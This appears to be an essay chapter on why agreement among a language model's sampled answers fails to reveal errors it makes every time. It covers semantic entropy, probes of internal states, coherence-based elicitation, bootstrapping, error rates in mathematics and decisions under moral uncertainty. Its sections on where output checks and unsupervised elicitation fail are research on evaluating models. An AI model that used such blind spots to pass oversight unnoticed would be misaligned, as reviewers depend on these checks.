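A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers often treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of error. One measure, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

−Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and a split of six to four gives 0.67.

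This measures scatter, so it should miss any error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how common such errors are and whether other checks find them. For each question, they took the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. This standard is strict, since an error that turns up in 95 percent of samples would meet it only about 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵).

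Researchers counted errors on science and trivia questions in nine Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The larger models were therefore more accurate, but disagreement among a model's answers could reveal a smaller share of its remaining errors.

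The table gives the AUROC of several checks on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the science questions. Each column uses the same number of errors.

| Check | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained reader of the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
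| The same reader combined with one for a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The definition of a self-consistent error largely explains the 0.46. If no error in the test shows any disagreement but one right answer in ten does, the check ties in nine pairs out of ten and ranks the wrong answer higher in the tenth, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't prevent those checks from working. The checks based on the model's own probabilities and on its opinion of its answer both became much weaker. The trained reader, a small network that predicts from the numbers inside the model whether an answer is right, did better. But it had learned from answers that somebody had already marked right or wrong, so it isn't a purely internal check. When Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia and tested it on science, its score on self-consistent errors was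 only 0.73.

In studies from 2026, sampling a model's answers repeatedly did little to expose confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) considered only answers to which a model gave at least 95 percent probability. Agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. A measure of how widely the model spread its remaining probability over other words did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while methods that read the models' internal states scored 0.77 to 0.92.

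Some errors leave a trace inside the model. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models and found that in 16 to 47 percent of wrong outputs, the model had given the right concept a probability of at least 20 percent. In the rest, the probability was lower, so a check for this kind of trace would have had little to detect.

Consistency can also be a poor way to choose between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes confirmed by clinicians, even after allowing for differences in benchmark scores.

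### What reasoning changes

The models that Tan and colleagues tested answered without a long chain of reasoning. Many newer models write one out before answering, which might break up repeated errors. Althoubi (*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Because both modes used the same model, training could not explain any difference between them.

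Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them "12" and two of them "15", the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47 percent.

Reasoning raised this figure for both models on all five sets of problems. For the smaller model, it rose from 38 to 51 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and from 65 to 77 percent on science questions with four options. If the model had picked among the three wrong options at random, its errors would have matched 33 percent of the time. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without.

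Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. On the mathematics set, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors expected from a single answer, with or without reasoning. A reviewer of a reasoning model's answers should therefore expect fewer errors but be less reassured when the answers agree.

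Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and problem set that Althoubi tried. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher probability, one measure of confidence, were more likely to be right when reasoning was off but less likely to be right when it was on.

Agreement can also come from something irrelevant to the question. Althoubi reports that when Ding (2026) reordered the options in a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent. Some of the agreement had come from a bias toward options in certain positions. A reviewer can find this bias by shuffling the options, much as the villager could repeat her reflection with the cases in a different order.

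Althoubi's own experiments used only fairly small models that anyone can download, and the strongest systems of 2026 may behave differently.

### Whether a second model makes the same errors

Tan and colleagues raised the trained reader's score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 by adding a second model. They ran Llama's answers through Qwen2.5 14B and applied a second reader to Qwen's internal states. They tried this because they had noticed that different models seldom repeat each other's errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time.

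The value of a second model's agreement depends heavily on this figure. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions in the same way every time, and 100 of its answers are wrong. A second model agrees with 90 percent of the right answers. These figures are invented:

| Share of the wrong answers that the second model repeats | Answers on which both agree | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
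| 10% | 820 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 870 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 900 | 10% |

In the first row, the second model's agreement removes most of the risk of error. In the last row, the second model repeats wrong answers as often as right ones, so its agreement is no evidence that an answer is right.

The 9.6 percent overlap was measured on one pair of models, and other pairs may overlap more. The second model was also much larger, so the overlap may be low simply because it answered more questions correctly. Two equally accurate models could share more errors, especially if they were trained on similar text. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some self-consistent errors, and a second model trained on that data could make the same errors.

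A second model may help more in checking answers if it comes from a different series. Tan and colleagues used two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, to check answers from Qwen2.5 7B, whose own reader scored 0.825. The small models' readers each scored 0.81 alone. Adding the Qwen reader to the original raised the score to 0.836, while adding the Llama reader raised it to 0.845. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if models from the same series share more errors.

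### Finding what a model knows from coherence alone

A model may contain information that its answers do not reveal. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to extract it without an answer key, called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into a pair of texts, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no". They then searched the model's internal states for a pattern that assigns each text a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, so as to minimise

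(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for contradictory claims. The second is zero if one of the two probabilities is zero. Burns and colleagues hoped that a pattern with both properties would track truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features also pass the test. Take any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. Then

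(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This rule gets a perfect score on the test, although it has nothing to do with truth. In practice, the search finds whatever feature is most prominent in the model's internal states. For example, when the text mentioned what a character believed, the search could find the character's opinion instead of the truth.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a more demanding requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of claims as true or false and searches for the labels with the highest score

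α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them.

One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and two similar claims about cheating on a programming test and writing correct code. The logical rule only requires each pair to contain one true and one false claim. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless satisfies it, and so does labelling lying and cheating as more harmless. The first labelling scores higher because it fits what the model has already learned about harm.

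The method did remarkably well. The table shows the percentage of claims that models labelled correctly after training on labels from each source, alongside the percentage for Burns's method. For the last task, the first column uses ordinary human labels instead of an answer key.

| Task | Known answers or human labels | Wen and colleagues' method | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78 | 77 | 67 |
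| Recognising common misconceptions | 92 | 91 | 63 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 66 | 68 | 53 |

It also guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for people. In these cases, searching for coherence worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers.

The result on misconceptions is notable because semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on questions from the same set. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can repeat a misconception and still contain enough information to recognise it. However, a model may have seen the benchmark's answers during training. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the Llama models' training data, but they also got good results with new data that could not have been in it.

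The search normally starts from a few random labels. Starting with all of them wrong reduced its accuracy only moderately, because it could revise them later. But the search also started from the model's predictions, which it used to evaluate every revision and never checked. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work that also depends on the original model. In this theory, coherence favours the labels to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model is a good guide because it has learned from a vast amount of text.

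Wen and colleagues tested a case where that guidance is missing. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to judge which of two poems was better, but it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favoured mentions of the sun, so making its judgements more coherent could not reveal the preference.

A more worrying failure occurs when something other than truth stands out to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One test used accurate and inaccurate political statements from both the left and the right, with accuracy unrelated to political leaning. Given a prompt to identify the accurate statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The tests did not include Wen and colleagues'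 full search, but they did include a method that needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

They also tried sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, such as 99 harmless computer commands for every malicious one. Another test mixed mathematics with political statements about what ought to be done. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political statements, which have no agreed answer. No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods, or adding training on easier questions with known answers, helped only partly.

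Whether the checks worked depended mainly on what the model or person started with. Searching for coherent answers recovered the truth when truth was the most prominent pattern that fitted the answers, just as confidence was a good guide when most of the considerations people shared favored the right answer. When another pattern was more prominent, the same search found that pattern instead, with no sign of error.

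Suppose someone hid the council's judgment about the labourers and tried to recover it from the other three judgments, which fit the harm and household principles equally well. Searching for coherence would lead to whichever principle came more naturally to the members. That would probably be the household principle, since they had all grown up in a valley where only members of its households counted.

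## Deciding how far to trust a result that passes every check

When a result has passed every available check, the passes are not themselves evidence that the checks are reliable. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of this mistake. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. One morning it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every morning, whatever the gauge reads. After some months she has recorded many correct readings and no mistakes, so she infers that the gauge is reliable.

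Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Her record is no evidence that the gauge works, because she would have compiled the same one with a broken gauge. To test the gauge, she needs a measurement that could differ from its reading, such as one from a dipstick. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the gauge works. A working gauge always matches the dipstick, and a broken one matches it a fifth of the time. A hundred entries in her own record would leave the probability that the gauge works at 50 percent, but one match with the dipstick would raise it to 83 percent, and three matches would raise it to 99 percent.

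The council could make the same mistake. Suppose it checks every year whether it has considered everyone whose interests count. It uses the charter to determine whose interests count, finds that it has considered all of them, and records another success. The forecaster who is certain that he is well calibrated merely because his forecasts are coherent is in a similar position.

Vogel aimed his example at the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. If Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, each step of her reasoning seems justified on this theory. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before they have grounds for thinking the source reliable.

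According to Titelbaum, such theories go wrong by permitting "no-lose investigations". Someone begins without justification for a claim, but knows in advance that her investigation will not count against the claim and will justify it if it is true. He illustrates this with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The jester tells true stories all evening. The king still has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, since he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

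A reading can even make a particular error more likely. Suppose Roxanne knows that her gauge is right 90 percent of the time, and thinks the tank is as likely to be full as not. Before she looks, there is a 5 percent chance that the gauge will read "full" when the tank isn't. If she then sees "full", the probability that the tank is full rises from 50 to 90 percent, but the probability that the gauge is wrongly reading "full" also rises, from 5 to 10 percent. In *Warrant transmission and entitlement*, Wright (2012) considers it undeniable that evidence for the premises of a valid argument can lower the probability of its conclusion.

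The usual reply is that people have to trust some sources they have not checked. William Alston argued that any case for the reliability of the senses relies on the senses at some point. Richard Foley argued that inquiry requires trusting one's own faculties in a way no argument can fully vindicate. James Van Cleve argued that a theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, adds that the stricter theories over-intellectualize knowledge. Those theories suggest that a small child can't know there is milk in her cup until she has considered whether her eyes are reliable. According to Titelbaum, Wright answers that people are entitled to trust basic sources such as perception from the start.

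This reply is persuasive about eyesight, but it doesn't show that a record of passed checks is evidence. If people are entitled to trust a source from the start, consulting it again adds nothing to that entitlement. And being entitled to rely on one's judgment in general doesn't show that a particular judgment, such as the council's about the labourers, is sound.

### What a pass is worth

Passing the checks is some evidence that a starting point is sound, if a flawed one might have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many flaws the checks can detect. Suppose a reviewer thinks a starting point has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and that half of such flaws are detectable. The checks catch 90 percent of the detectable flaws and never raise a false alarm.

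Imagine 1,000 such starting points. Of these, 700 are sound, 150 have a noticeable flaw and 150 have an invisible one. The checks catch 135 of the noticeable flaws and miss 15. That leaves 865 starting points that pass, of which 165 are flawed, so a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 30 percent to about 19 percent. With f for the probability of a flaw before the checks, n for the share of flaws that are noticeable and c for the share of those that the checks catch, the calculation is:

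P(flawed | pass) = f(1 − nc) / (1 − fnc)

= 0.3 × 0.55 / 0.865 ≈ 0.19

Checks that caught every noticeable flaw would lower the probability only to 150 / 850, about 18 percent. A mediocre check of a new kind could lower it further. If hearing from outsiders could expose 50 of the 150 invisible flaws, and did so half the time, it would remove 25 flawed starting points. The probability would fall to 140 / 840, about 17 percent, even if the old checks still missed 15 noticeable flaws.

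These results depend on the share of invisible flaws, which the checks can't supply. Suppose the reviewer has records of 1,000 past reflections, of which 135 failed. If she knows that the checks catch 90 percent of noticeable flaws, she can infer that about 150 starting points had one. But every row of this table fits her records equally well:

| Noticeable flaws | Invisible flaws | Failures | Passes | Flawed starting points among the passes |
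|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 135 | 865 | 15 (2%) |
| 150 | 150 | 135 | 865 | 165 (19%) |
| 150 | 450 | 135 | 865 | 465 (54%) |

To choose between the rows, she needs evidence from somewhere else.

### Evidence from past societies

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, draws on history to argue that present-day Western societies are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, as with slavery.

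Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it naive to assume that the present generation is the first without such blind spots. The first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

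He also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. It can be mistaken about whose interests count, what harms them, how to punish crimes, or how much it owes to foreigners and future people. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that her society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The probability that it is making none is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, so it is more likely than not to be making at least one.

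Williams considers this figure conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the mistakes exclude each other. For example, a society can't punish the same crimes both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the probability of at least one would be 75 percent. But if the 15 judgments all came from the same source and were either all right or all wrong, that probability would be only 5 percent. Someone who uses the argument therefore needs to know how her judgments are related as well as how confident she is in each.

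A relativist can reject both arguments. One reader of *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post about Williams's article, agreed that later generations may condemn the present one but denied that there is any one true frame of reference. Others hold that morality excuses people who could not have known better. Williams answers that a sincere Nazi might deserve less punishment than a cynical one, but still lived a terrible life by moral standards. This answer will convince only those who already think that sincere people can be gravely wrong, and Williams says he is writing mainly for other moral realists.

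People who want to trust their present moral judgments also get no help from the objection that the inductive argument undermines itself by using those judgments to condemn the past. Either they are right to condemn earlier societies, in which case sincere people often go badly wrong, or they are making a serious moral mistake themselves.

Even so, the reviewer can't get the figure she needs from history. Most past societies did not spend years testing their principles against their judgments, so they may have erred more often than people who do. Some of their errors could also be noticed at the time, since slavery had critics in Aristotle's day. On the other hand, historians can count only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

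### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematicians reason strictly and usually come to agree on whether a proof is right, so their mistakes show how many errors can survive careful reasoning and expert review. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, looked at 84 reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist who read published papers unusually closely. In 28 of them, Bergman reported what Lamport judged to be a serious error, and in 11 of those 28, a result itself was incorrect. The sample is small, comes from one field and isn't random, so the true rates could be quite different.

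Errors can spread from paper to paper. Among the first eight papers with incorrect results, two relied on theorems from other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Brent's *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* describes another case in which an incorrect published result led a later author to make further errors.

Errors that pass every check can last a long time. A list kept by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein includes a 2004 proof about an encryption method that became an international standard. In 2018, two researchers found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the method. The list also cites the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who observed that people hardly ever check a difficult argument by a trusted author in detail if it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

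More often, though, the proof is wrong but the theorem is true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that admits its evidence is anecdotal, repeats a story about David Hilbert's collected papers. An editor spent three years correcting them, and only one needed major changes to its theorems. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates papers on economics and computation into a computer-checkable form, has found some true theorems with incorrect proofs but no fatal mistakes so far.

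In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading journal into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean. Seven of the papers contained theorems that were false as printed, mostly because of trivial omissions, such as failing to exclude the case where a logarithm is zero. By October 2026, Lean had accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 papers, with the false statements corrected.

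Browning and colleagues' own mistakes are more relevant to reflection. After human reviewers had examined all 50 translations, an audit by AI models found errors in 11 of them. Lean can establish that a proof follows from its axioms and definitions, but not that the translated theorem means the same as the original, so a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem would pass. The team found the errors because they added a different kind of check, though nobody can tell from the audit how many errors both kinds missed.

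Larger surveys are not necessarily better. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used language models to look for errors in tens of thousands of papers, but it gives one field's error rate as 6.1 percent in some passages and 0 percent in others.

None of these rates applies directly to moral reflection, but people reasoning about whose interests count probably make at least as many serious errors as mathematicians do. A theorem may also be true even if its proof is flawed, because mathematicians have examples and other results to guide them. The council has little besides its own judgment to suggest that the household principle is right.

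### Including the chance that the argument is flawed

A reviewer who has even a rough idea of how often arguments fail can include it in her estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. This is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is:

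P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen if it is. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the risk of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be flawed without deserving retraction.

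"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of calculation, model and theory. Repeating a calculation can often reveal an error in it. But repeating the calculation would not have shown Lord Kelvin that his estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low. The estimate left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about yet.

Before a particle collider opened in New York State, physicists argued that it was safe because natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with other evidence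 and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held up despite the flaw.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. But if both rely on a premise that has one chance in 2,000 of being false, both will be flawed at least 500 times in a million.

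The method matters most for extreme probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a disaster at another collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that his reasoning contains a mistake must be far larger, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual risk.

The same formula applies to the council. Suppose its reasoning implies that there is only a 1 percent chance that the exclusion is wrong. The reviewer thinks there is a 19 percent chance that the starting point is flawed even though it passed, and a 50 percent chance that the exclusion is wrong if so. Her overall probability is

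0.01 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.10

or about ten times the council's figure. If the council's own figure had been 40 percent, the same correction would have raised it only to 42. The 50 percent is her weakest number, because it describes what is true when the reasoning fails. If she replaced it with 10 percent, the total would be about 3 percent.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but if the argument's figure is close to zero, almost any alternative will be higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the worry that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit nearly everything. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

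They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent makes the overall probability about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Acting on a result that may be wrong

A 10 percent chance of being wrong may be acceptable for some decisions and not for others. Suppose the council could open a mine that would permanently poison the water in the labourers' home villages. The mine would bring the valley 20 units of benefit and do 300 units of harm if the labourers' interests count. If the charter is right, the mine is worth 20, but with a 10 percent chance that the charter is wrong, its expected value is 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −10.

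The council could also wait ten years, then open the mine unless it has discovered by then that the labourers' interests count. Waiting reduces the mine's value to the valley from 20 to 15. The table shows the expected value of each option for different chances that the council, if mistaken, would discover its mistake in that time.

| | No chance of discovery | 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
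| Open the mine now | −10 | −10 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | −15 | +11 |
| Never open it | 0 | 0 |

Delay is worthwhile only if it gives the council a good enough chance of finding the mistake. If the council spends the ten years repeating its old checks, it will open the mine anyway and have lost the extra income. Similarly, a mine that the council can close is safer than one whose damage is permanent, but only if someone would notice the harm and the council would care about it. The calculation also assumes that the members can compare the labourers' losses with their own gains on a single scale, which is itself a moral judgment.

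Williams recommends preparing for the discovery of mistakes nobody has identified yet. A society can save money for reforms and compensating victims, and it can avoid making its policies hard to change. He criticises the US constitutional amendment that prohibited alcohol because it stopped later majorities from ending the ban even after they saw its effects. He prefers sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. For the council, a sunset clause would put the exclusion back on the agenda, but the same nine members would probably renew it unless the labourers could speak first.

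He would also make large sacrifices to speed up moral and scientific progress, if there were reason to think they would work. He suggests considering measures such as less privacy and a medical system that does less to relieve the suffering of the elderly and dying. He admits that extreme measures might themselves be mistakes that people later have to correct. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because the measures would certainly cause suffering but might not lead to any discoveries.

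Doing as little as possible is also risky. Williams points out that people may have duties to help others as well as not to harm them, and that a society which avoided all risks would leave its children as ignorant as it was. Waiting can also prolong a wrong. If the council is mistreating the labourers, they suffer for another harvest each time it postpones a decision. So although the members' doubt is a reason to delay the mine, it is no reason to put off hearing the labourers.

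The long reflection would be a similar delay on a much larger scale, and MacAskill thinks humanity could accept the delay. But Ord's condition, that people be sufficiently confident before each bold step, may be impossible to meet. In the earlier example, the council's existing checks could never raise its confidence that its starting point was sound above about 82 percent. If it required 95 percent, it would have to wait forever, lower its standard or find new checks.

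More time would help most where new people or new evidence could challenge the result. It may do less to correct mistakes about chickens or people who do not yet exist because, as Forethought noted, they cannot protest.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that people can leave such decisions to better versions of themselves. He argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate who they would become under ideal conditions, and often have to create themselves here and now. The council's members might become very different people after ten years living with the labourers than after ten years refining the charter, and the two versions might disagree about the exclusion. The members would have to use their present judgments to decide which version to trust, and a realist would add that they could choose the wrong one.
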